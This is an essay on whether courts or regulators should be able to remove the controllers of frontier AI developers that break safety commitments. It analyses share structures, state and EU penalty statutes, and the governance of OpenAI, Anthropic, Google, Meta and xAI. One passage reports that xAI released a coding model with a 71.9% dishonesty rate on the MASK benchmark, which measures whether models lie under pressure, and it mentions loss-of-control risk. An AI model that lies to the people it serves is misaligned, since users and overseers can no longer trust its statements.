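# Forced change of control as a sanction for AI developers that breach safety commitments

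## What a forced change of control is and what AI safety law now allows

A forced change of control is an order from a court or regulator that moves control of a company from its present holder to someone else, or a settlement with the same effect that the company signs under threat of such an order. Control means the power to choose a company's directors and so direct its decisions. The controller is the person, trust, foundation or company with that power.

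Forced change of control is an old remedy in banking and corporate law. Whether it could or should apply to artificial intelligence is a newer question, and it concerns the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each has published promises about how it will test its models, what safeguards it will add and, in some cases, when it would stop. Such a promise is a safety commitment, whether the company made it voluntarily, by contract or because a statute required it.

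Developers have broken some of these commitments and withdrawn others, and in the United States the penalties for doing so are small. Critics have proposed licensing, revoking corporate charters, making controllers liable and banning the deployment of particular models. Hardly any have explicitly proposed that a controller should lose control because the company broke a safety commitment. The cases for and against that sanction therefore rest mostly on inference from related proposals and from other industries.

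### Control without ownership

A shareholder can control a company without owning most of it, though the two usually go together. In a company with a billion shares, for example, the founder might hold 100 million shares with ten votes each, while the public holds 900 million with one vote each. This is called a dual-class share structure. The founder would own 10% of the equity, and so would receive a tenth of any dividend and a tenth of the price if someone bought the company. But the founder would cast 1 billion of the 1.9 billion votes, or 52.6%, which is enough to elect every director under ordinary majority voting.

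Now suppose a court converts the founder's shares to one vote each. The founder's votes fall to 100 million out of a new total of 1,000 million, or 10%. The founder keeps every share, still receives a tenth of whatever the company pays its shareholders, and can still sell, though probably at a lower price because the shares no longer carry control of the company.

If a founder owns a fraction f of the equity in shares with k votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's fraction of the votes is kf ÷ (kf + 1 − f). The founder keeps a majority as long as f is larger than 1 ÷ (k + 1), which is about 9.1% of the equity at ten votes a share and about 4.8% at twenty. So a founder can sell nine tenths of a company to pay for chips and still have the final say on whether to release a model.

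A fine does not change who holds the votes. If the company in the example pays $1 billion, the founder loses roughly $100 million through the value of the shares, and public shareholders lose the other $900 million.

### The forms an order can take

Converting or suspending votes is the narrowest way to move control. Power passes to the remaining shareholders, who may be too scattered to use it, in which case the sitting board gains the most.

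Removing directors or officers can achieve less, though it looks more drastic, because a founder with 52.6% of the votes can elect loyal replacements at the next meeting. Removal changes control only if the order also stops the founder from choosing the successors or gives someone else a veto over them.

A court can instead appoint a custodian, an outsider who runs the company or holds its shares for a time. Receivers and conservators do similar work under other laws. Ownership does not change, but the custodian has control during the appointment, and someone has to decide who gets it afterwards.

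The effect of a compelled sale depends largely on the company's charter. If the ten-vote shares keep their extra votes after the sale, whoever buys the block becomes the new controller. Many dual-class charters instead convert such shares to ordinary ones when they are sold. The founder would then need to sell only about 9.1 million of the 100 million shares to drop below half the votes. But a holder with 49.9% of the votes would still win nearly every vote if the rest were scattered among public shareholders, so an order that stopped there would change control formally but do little in practice.

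The state can also take the shares itself, with or without compensation, and become the controller. It can go further and ask a court to dissolve the company by revoking its charter. The company's chips, contracts and model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) then go to creditors, buyers or whomever the court approves. The effect on safety depends on who gets the weights.

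An order to sell one business unit differs from a forced change of control. If a court made a frontier developer sell its coding product, the founder would still pick the directors of the company that trains the models. The distinction is harder to apply when the developer is part of a larger group, as Google's AI laboratory is part of Alphabet. An order to sell the laboratory would leave Alphabet's controllers in charge of Alphabet but end their control of the laboratory, so for AI safety purposes it would be a forced change of control.

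### When a broken promise is a breach

Any sanction for breach needs a commitment specific enough to break and a clear rule about who may change it. A developer that publishes a policy voluntarily can rewrite or ignore it and suffer only some embarrassment, but one that signs a contract or settlement with a public authority, as OpenAI has with two state attorneys general, cannot change the terms alone. The statutory framework combines elements of both, since it requires the developer to publish and follow a safety policy but lets the developer write it.

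That mixture grew out of the voluntary promises. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that, at the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, with risk thresholds that would trigger specific safeguards. Gallagher is a critic who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies. Two of her cases show the difference between breaking a policy and revising one.

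The first concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In its Risk Management Framework, published on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set thresholds for two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes one numerical threshold, the condition for deploying a system, as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model lies when a prompt gives it reason to. About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose own documentation reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

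xAI did not acknowledge a violation. It gave two reasons for thinking the release safe, which a coda to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reproduces: the model had weaker dual-use capabilities (those with both harmless and dangerous applications) than Grok 4, and xAI expected people to use it for coding, not as a general assistant, so the MASK result did not raise serious concerns. As an argument about risk this might be right, although Gallagher objects that loss of control is if anything a bigger worry for a model that acts on its own in a codebase. As a defence against the charge of breach it is weak, because the condition as quoted has no exception for coding models. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the release as a violation that September. xAI's best textual defence is probably one it did not lead with: the framework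 introduced its thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize", and the company had kept the right to adjust the document over time.

Nobody could fine xAI for any of this because California's penalty provision took effect only on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). On 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a new framework and declared that it complied with the Californian act. xAI (2026) issued another version on 30 June. By January, a statute backed what had been a voluntary promise in August. If xAI had the same threshold in a statutory framework today and released the same model, the state could sue.

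Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the strongest of the voluntary frameworks, in Gallagher's judgement, because it promised that if a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would put a given safeguard in place or pause. In February 2026 the company published version 3.0, which dropped the core promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the old rules had put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, pointed to competitors who were not slowing down.

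On this account, Anthropic's decision may have been a bad one, but it was not a breach. The company changed its rule publicly and gave reasons, and it did not train or release a model in violation of a rule then in force. The Responsible Scaling Policy was also not the document that bound it in law. Shortly before California's act took effect, Anthropic had published a separate and thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which by Gallagher's reading defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Even if the company had used the stronger policy for compliance, the change would have been lawful. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a developer to make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have copied the rule.

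Read literally, the 30-day period for publishing a change starts when the developer modifies its framework, so a company in xAI's position could raise its threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. A court might reject that reading, because the same section requires the developer to publish the framework it follows. But the company could still argue for it, and wording this unclear would be a strange basis for forcing a change of control.

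Some disputes about what a policy means fall between these two cases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. Google promises new evaluations after a material gain in performance. When an updated Deep Think mode more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning benchmark, Google first told Gallagher's group that the earlier model's evaluations covered the update, then said it had run additional ones. No independent body settles such questions before a model is released.

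Most frameworks would give such a body little basis for finding a breach. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scoring involved judgement and covered only what the documents promise, not what the companies do. Most companies qualified their most important decisions, including the decision to pause, with "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under the Californian act.

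xAI's breach is the easiest to prove because xAI committed to a specific number. A company that had promised to "consider honesty results as appropriate" could have released the same model without breaching its commitment. Heavier sanctions for breach therefore strengthen a perverse incentive to write vague commitments.

### Penalties in the four statutes

Four enacted laws now attach penalties to frontier safety duties. California's SB 53 came first. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to disclose their owners from the same date, and to publish a framework and submit to audits from 1 January 2028. The European Union's AI Act puts the Commission in charge of general-purpose models. *Article 101* of the Act sets the fines, and *Article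 93* lists the measures the Commission can demand.

| Law | Highest penalty for breach of safety duties | Who enforces it | Other sanctions for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | None specified |
| New York State Legislature, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | $1,000 a day for failing to file an ownership disclosure |
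| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | $1,000 a day for failing to file an ownership disclosure |
| European Commission, AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |

The three state laws share most of their text. Their framework duties and main penalties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding year. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish the required documents, makes a materially false statement about its safety practices, fails to report a serious incident or fails to comply with its own framework. The laws excuse a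 false statement if it was made honestly and was reasonable at the time. They have no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so xAI's sincere belief that its coding model was safe would not have been a defence to that violation. It might have lowered the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Gallagher compares California's $1 million maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate of nearly $20 billion, both from early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would have taken in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Penalties for multiple violations can add up, but none of the three legislatures specified how to count a developer's departures from its framework, whether by model, by day or by broken promise.

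California's legislators had considered larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that an earlier Californian bill would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing power, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

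The European fines are similar in size. A 3% fine on a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. The better-known figure of 7% or €35 million, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* reproduces, applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as those listed in Article 5 of the act, and not to a general-purpose developer's ordinary safety duties.

Besides fining a developer, the Commission may request under Article 93 that it comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available. A developer that fails to comply with a request can be fined, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows. If a developer offers commitments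 during talks with the Commission's AI Office, the Commission can make them binding by decision, and the developer can then no longer revise them on its own. The American frameworks lack this constraint. All of these measures are conduct remedies, which direct what the company must or must not do but leave its owners and directors in place.

None of the four laws, in its provisions on penalties and measures, gives a court or regulator the power to force a change of control. The American laws use the concept of control only to define an affiliate, so that a developer cannot fall below the revenue threshold by splitting itself into several companies. They also lack an express power to halt a model, which some proposals for restraining developers would add.

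New York comes closest to requiring developers to disclose who controls them. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the preceding five years. If it is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. The developer must file again every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. Illinois asks for the same information every year.

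The filing requirement works as a register rather than a licence, because the legislature gave the office no power to reject a filing on the grounds that an owner is unfit. A developer that never files owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its share of the office's running costs. The office may write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, but these powers fall far short of a power to remove an owner.

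The thresholds also measure the wrong thing for identifying who controls a company. They refer to a beneficial "interest", which the New York act does not define. If it means equity, the founder in the example above, who holds 10% of a publicly traded company and 52.6% of its votes, would not be listed. If the company were private, the founder would be listed, but the entry would have to include only the ownership stake, not the votes. A trust that appointed most of the board but owned almost no equity could be left off the list in either case.

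Illinois's act is more useful to a future sanction because it produces evidence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the act is the first in the United States to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Each year an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Gallagher's objection applies here too, since an auditor will probably pass a company whose framework is empty. But a court would want a record like repeated findings of material deviation, made by someone other than a watchdog or a journalist, before it took a step as serious as replacing a controller.

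Federal policy has so far moved away from duties of this kind. The White House's legislative recommendations of 20 March 2026 asked Congress to override state AI laws and, by Gallagher's account, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. California's legislators anticipated this risk and wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A later state or federal bill could add a power to force a change of control.

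For now, any power to force a change of control has to come from outside AI law, and the state legislatures deliberately preserved that option. All three acts provide that their duties are cumulative with those under other laws and that they do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". An attorney general who could remove a company's directors or seek its dissolution before SB 53 can still do so.

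## Who controls the frontier developers, and how they differ from the owners of other regulated firms

The effect of a forced change of control depends on who loses control. Founders control Google, Meta and xAI through shares that carry extra votes. At OpenAI a charitable foundation chooses the board, and Anthropic divides that power between its founders and a trust. Banks, casinos and utilities rarely have a foundation or trust that can override investors to protect the company's stated mission, so their regulators have little experience of removing one.

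### Founders with extra votes

Alphabet, Google's parent, has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the ten-vote class. In Alphabet's recent annual filings, they together held slightly more than half of all votes while owning roughly a tenth of the equity, though neither had a majority alone. Both gave up their executive posts in 2019 but stayed on the board, so an order that removed the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not end their control of Google.

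Control of Meta is simpler because Mark Zuckerberg is its founder, chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. In 2025 he held about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the equity, because his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat the proposal on his own and has done so.

xAI no longer has shareholders of its own. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and paid in shares, so whoever elects SpaceX's directors now controls the AI laboratory too. An earlier filing with the Federal Communications Commission put Musk's holding at about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. The purchase of xAI and the stock-market listing that followed in June will have changed both figures, but from that starting point he was unlikely to lose his majority. SpaceX raised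 $75 billion in the listing at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so the new public investors bought only about 4% of the company.

SpaceX's merger with xAI makes a sanction against xAI harder to design. An order that removed Musk from control of SpaceX over a broken AI safety commitment would also change who controls NASA's astronaut launches. To avoid this, a court would have to order SpaceX to sell xAI.

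### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and took about 26% of the equity, plus a warrant that could increase its stake. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% on a diluted basis. The Foundation controls the board despite its smaller stake, because a special class of shares gives it the right to appoint and replace the company's directors.

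The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians" and class OpenAI's as fully insulated because investors cannot dismiss them.

State officials have more leverage than the investors. The Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise it, and they obtained several promises before they allowed the reorganisation. OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security questions. A Foundation committee can halt the release of a model even if the company thinks it safe, and the attorneys general get 21 days' notice of major changes to the Foundation's rights. No comparable agreement is known to bind the controllers of the other four developers.

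It is less clear how effective the Foundation's formal power would be in a crisis. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

### Anthropic before and after its listing

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the listing changed who can overrule whom.

Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, lists who filled them in October. Ordinary shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred shares elected one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, had the right to elect four, a majority, but had left one of its seats vacant. If its three directors had voted against the other three, they would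 have lost, because Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie.

Investors also had a way to get rid of the Trust. Anthropic had disclosed that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The full terms were never public, and loops found no such provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. The certificate allows the Trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one only with the Trust's agreement, and loops presumes that the override is in the unpublished trust agreement.

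Anthropic's new share structure has five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also traces the structure to the New York Times Company, where a family trust elects most of the directors through a separate class of shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, which The Tech Portal gives as four of the seven directors. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it has to choose directors who will.

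The founders decide almost everything else. Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own, holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* adds that any four of the seven can decide how to vote that share.

This is a stronger form of control than Zuckerberg's. His share of the votes falls when he sells stock or Meta issues more to other people, but the Class F share carries 50.1% however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The founders also own ordinary shares, about 13% of the company, with between 241 million and 245 million each by the count in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which includes some options. On the terms that Anthropic gives, the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes if a court made them sell all of these shares, so an order to change control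 would have to cover the Class F share itself.

It is less clear what became of the investors' power to override the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule it. Employees get their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters. Anthropic states that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, which leaves room for such an exception. If Mowshowitz is right, the override has moved from outside investors to the founders, who run the company, and their employees. The Trust would then be a weak check on the executives, since they could overrule it with enough support from their staff.

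The founders' control can expire. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The Trust would then be the only holder of special votes. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from that point, though he thinks its members look like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

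### Influence without votes

Some companies with power over these developers have no voting rights. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, but neither can vote its stake. Both hold Class N stock, which carries no votes until the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Converting all of its convertible notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.8%, but Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) notes that Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership.

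Both companies also sell Anthropic the computing power it runs on. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) names seven suppliers, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which is SpaceX's current name for its AI business. Musk therefore controls both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its suppliers. Google is also both a competitor and a supplier, and it owns stock in Anthropic.

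Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that this kind of dependence can defeat a mission guardian. He uses "aligned structuring" for arrangements that divide a startup's control and profits so that the public interest comes before profit, such as OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's Trust. These arrangements allocate board seats and vetoes, but a startup also needs money, computing power and knowledge, and Weiss argues that whoever supplies them can put pressure on the guardians. Even guardians who wanted exactly what society wants might give in if the company would otherwise fail.

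His second objection concerns competence. A company can behave unsafely because its managers put profit first or because they fail to notice a danger. Disinterested outsiders help with the conflict of interest, but they usually know less about the product than the founders do, so they may be worse at spotting the danger.

Weiss is also sceptical of caps on investors' profits, which OpenAI used until its reorganisation. A cap restrains only an investor who wants the capped return. A large technology company may care more about early access to a model, or about selling computing power to its developer. Amazon fits this description fairly well, since it can earn money from selling cloud services to Anthropic whatever happens to its shares in the company.

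Weiss's argument is mostly theoretical, and suppliers can also depend on developers. A supplier that has built data centres for one large customer would suffer if that customer failed, and a developer with seven suppliers can play them off against each other. But Weiss advises regulators to look at how power is actually allocated before trusting the formal structure, and that advice applies to sanctions as much as to safeguards.

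Competition authorities have mostly found that they lack the power to act on these relationships. Vaithyanathan, an analyst at the Digital Policy Alert, counts eight deals between leading AI laboratories and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities concluded that nearly all of them fell outside merger law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reached that conclusion about Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Mistral and about Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Germany's cartel office reached it about Microsoft and OpenAI, and Brazil's authority about Microsoft and Mistral, Google and Character.AI, and Nvidia and Run:ai.

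The count is rough because Vaithyanathan names six distinct deals, some of which more than one authority reviewed, and includes Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing chips and does not train frontier models. The British authority did examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an AI startup, on its merits and cleared it. Brazil used a discretionary power to order a review because it considered the deal an ordinary acquisition in substance.

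The reasoning in the Microsoft and OpenAI case explains the pattern. The British authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy through its investment, informal access to OpenAI's governance, exclusive supply of computing power and exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. But it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had begun to find other investors and suppliers. Vaithyanathan objects that OpenAI never became independent of Microsoft and that the relationship has since become a 27% stake. This seems slightly unfair to the authority, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power in the restructuring that produced the stake. Vaithyanathan concedes that a test broad enough to cover such influence would also cover ordinary investment.

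A forced change of control would also miss influence that falls short of control. If Microsoft and Amazon do not control the developers they supply, a court has no control to take from them. A supplier that had pressed a developer to release a model early would keep its contracts and have the same leverage over whoever took control next.

New York's disclosure register will not show much of this either. While Anthropic was private, the 5% threshold would have covered Amazon and Google. Now that it is listed, the threshold is 50%, so neither would have to appear. Securities filings provide the missing information for listed companies, at least on shareholdings.

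### How Delaware and Texas protect controllers

Shareholders who cannot outvote a controller can sometimes sue one. Two states have recently made that harder.

Delaware, where Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in March 2025. It mainly concerns deals in which the controller has an interest on both sides, such as a developer's purchase of chips from another company that its founder owns. Under earlier Delaware case law, a controller needed the approval of both independent directors and independent shareholders to be fully protected from a lawsuit over such a deal. SB 21 created safe harbours that protect most of these deals if either group approves. Only a deal that takes the company private still needs both approvals for protection.

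The act also defines a controlling stockholder as anyone who has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the directors, or at least a third of the votes plus managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's. Read literally, this definition covers mission guardians. The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of OpenAI's board and the Trust chooses most of Anthropic's, so each appears to be a controlling stockholder in the same legal sense as Zuckerberg would be. Anthropic probably has two controlling stockholders, the Trust and Founder LLC.

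SB 21 also limits what controllers owe in damages. They are no longer liable to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, but they remain liable for disloyalty, bad faith and knowingly breaking the law. The last exception matters more now that a developer can break the law by ignoring its own safety framework. A controller who ordered a release knowing it would violate that framework might lose the protection, though no court has yet applied the act to such a case.

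Texas goes further in some respects. SpaceX moved its incorporation there from Delaware in February 2024, shortly after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies bar shareholders from bringing a derivative suit (a claim made on the company's behalf) unless they hold a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3%. At SpaceX's listing valuation, 3% would be about $53 billion of stock. Very few investors could meet that threshold, and any that did would have strong reasons not to damage the share price.

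Anthropic's listing made one kind of shareholder suit easier to bring. Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, but in a private company they need to own 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, the threshold at Anthropic fell from about $22 billion to $2 million, or roughly 24,000 shares. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because directors need only show that they made a rational attempt to balance the two.

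SB 21 and the Texas rules govern claims by shareholders and by the company itself, so they would not stop an attorney general or regulator who had a separate power to act against a controller. They affect a sanction indirectly, because weaker private checks on a controller make the case for discipline depend more on public ones.

### Compared with a bank, a casino and a utility

Most owners of dangerous or sensitive businesses in the United States needed a regulator's approval before they took over. The founders of the AI companies took control without such approval because no law required it, although the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed from the start that AI could be dangerous.

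| | Bank | Casino | Utility owned by investors | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone vet the controller first? | Yes, banking regulators | Yes, gaming regulators | Usually, a state commission | No |
| Profit or mission? | Profit, except at mutuals and credit unions | Profit, except at tribal casinos | Profit, at prices the commission approves | Profit at Google, Meta and xAI; a mission guardian at OpenAI and, in part, at Anthropic |
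| Who can replace the controller? | Owners by selling; regulators in serious cases | Owners by selling; regulators if they find an owner unsuitable | Owners by selling, with the commission's consent | Founders by selling, or by leaving at Anthropic; guardians mostly choose their own successors |
| Wealth compared with possible harm | Far less than the cost of a large bank's failure | Usually enough | Less than the cost of the worst accidents | Far less than the cost of a catastrophe |
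| Influence of suppliers and lenders | Depositors and lenders can withdraw money | Some suppliers, who need licences too | Lenders and fuel suppliers | Cloud and chip companies, which nobody vets for this role |
| Licence that the state can withdraw? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most states | No |

The largest practical difference is that frontier developers do not need an equivalent licence to operate. A gaming regulator that finds a casino's owner unsuitable can tell the casino to buy the owner out or close, and the casino will normally comply because it cannot operate unlicensed. To force a change of control at a frontier developer, a court would have to find legal authority over the shares or the directors themselves.

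A frontier developer, like a bank or a utility but unlike a casino, could cause more damage than its owners could pay for. Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing wildfire claims that it expected could exceed $30 billion. Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times Australia, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The seven founders' ordinary shares were worth about $141 billion at the offer price, or roughly $20 billion per founder. If an incident cost $1 trillion, those shares would cover about a seventh of it, and probably much less at their price after the incident.

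The trustees of Anthropic's Trust own no stake that a court could take. This is deliberate, because people without shares have no financial reason to favour profit over safety. It also means that a financial penalty on the company costs the trustees nothing. Removing them from office is one of the few sanctions that would affect them directly.

Gaming law also regulates suppliers. Nevada, for example, requires companies that make or distribute gambling machines to hold licences, on the theory that a casino's important suppliers can corrupt it as easily as its owners can. No American AI law requires Amazon, Nvidia or Microsoft to be licensed on the grounds that they have power over a developer.

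### Removing a founder and removing a guardian

A banking regulator that removes a controller seldom has to worry that the controller was the bank's main internal safeguard. This is a central concern at two of the five American developers considered here, OpenAI and Anthropic, where self-appointed guardians can override investors whose interests conflict sharply with the mission. Fried and Reiter know of only one other firm with this arrangement, the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's.

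Suppose Anthropic released a model in breach of its statutory safety framework, and a court had the power to change who controls the company. If the court cancelled the founders' Class F share, public shareholders would elect three directors and the Trust would still elect four. The Trust would probably be stronger, since the founders could no longer join with employees to overrule it. The court could get a similar result more slowly by ordering five of the seven founders to leave Founder LLC, because Anthropic's rules would then end the founders' special votes after about 18 months.

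If the court cancelled the Trust's share instead, the founders could probably elect the whole board with their 50.1%. The executives in charge at the time of the breach would then have more power than before. Both orders would be a forced change of control, and a statute that simply authorised courts to "remove the controller" might permit either.

At OpenAI, no founder holds controlling votes, so an order to transfer control would have to take it from the Foundation, a charity. The power to elect directors would then pass to Microsoft, the other investors and the employees who own shares, unless the court gave it to someone else. The attorneys general would also lose much of their leverage, because they exercise it through the Foundation.

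Google, Meta and xAI have no guardian that a forced change of control would remove, but removing the founder would still have a drawback. A founder with secure voting control can delay a profitable model without fear of dismissal, while a board that answers to scattered investors may find that harder. But that founder can also ignore everyone who asks for a delay, so which effect matters more depends on the founder.

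Guardians can be at fault too. The Foundation's safety committee might approve a release that plainly broke OpenAI's commitments, or Anthropic's trustees might leave seats empty while the executives acted unchecked. If Weiss is right that guardians often lack the leverage to resist investors and suppliers, removing a weak guardian would lose less oversight than its formal powers suggest.

In such a case the court could replace the people who exercise control without moving their powers elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so an order could install new trustees while leaving the Class T share, and its right to elect most of the board, in the Trust. Whoever chose those trustees would indirectly choose most of Anthropic's board.

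## The case for regulators who can remove unfit controllers

Regulators already require anyone who wants the power to choose a bank's or casino's directors to satisfy them about their honesty, competence and finances, and those who later fall short can lose control. The case for treating frontier developers the same way is that permission to control a dangerous activity should be conditional. If a controller breaks the company's safety commitments, the regulator should be able to put someone else in charge.

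Milder sanctions leave the controller who chose to break the commitment in charge of the next decision. A fine falls mostly on the other shareholders, as the dual-class example showed. An order to withdraw a model corrects one decision, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is only the last of potentially hundreds. The earlier ones include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. No regulator could review them all, but it could form a view on whether the controller makes them honestly.

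Some of the harm may also be impossible to repair. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that if the AI companies' own warnings are right, the law has to intervene before the damage, because nobody could undo it or pay for it afterwards. On that view, a regulator should be able to act before a controller that has ignored two safety thresholds ignores a third.

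Severe sanctions also make mild ones work. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a warning has little force if the company knows an order will never follow. They write that bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every time they withdraw a licence. The figure is rhetorical, but the reasoning is sound. They cite Credit Suisse as an example of failure. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A regulator might be just as reluctant to act against a developer whose models thousands of businesses depend on.

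Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each laboratory who can halt a defined set of actions, at first under a contract and eventually under a statute. Their proposal, like the other AI proposals in this family, does not include a forced change of control.

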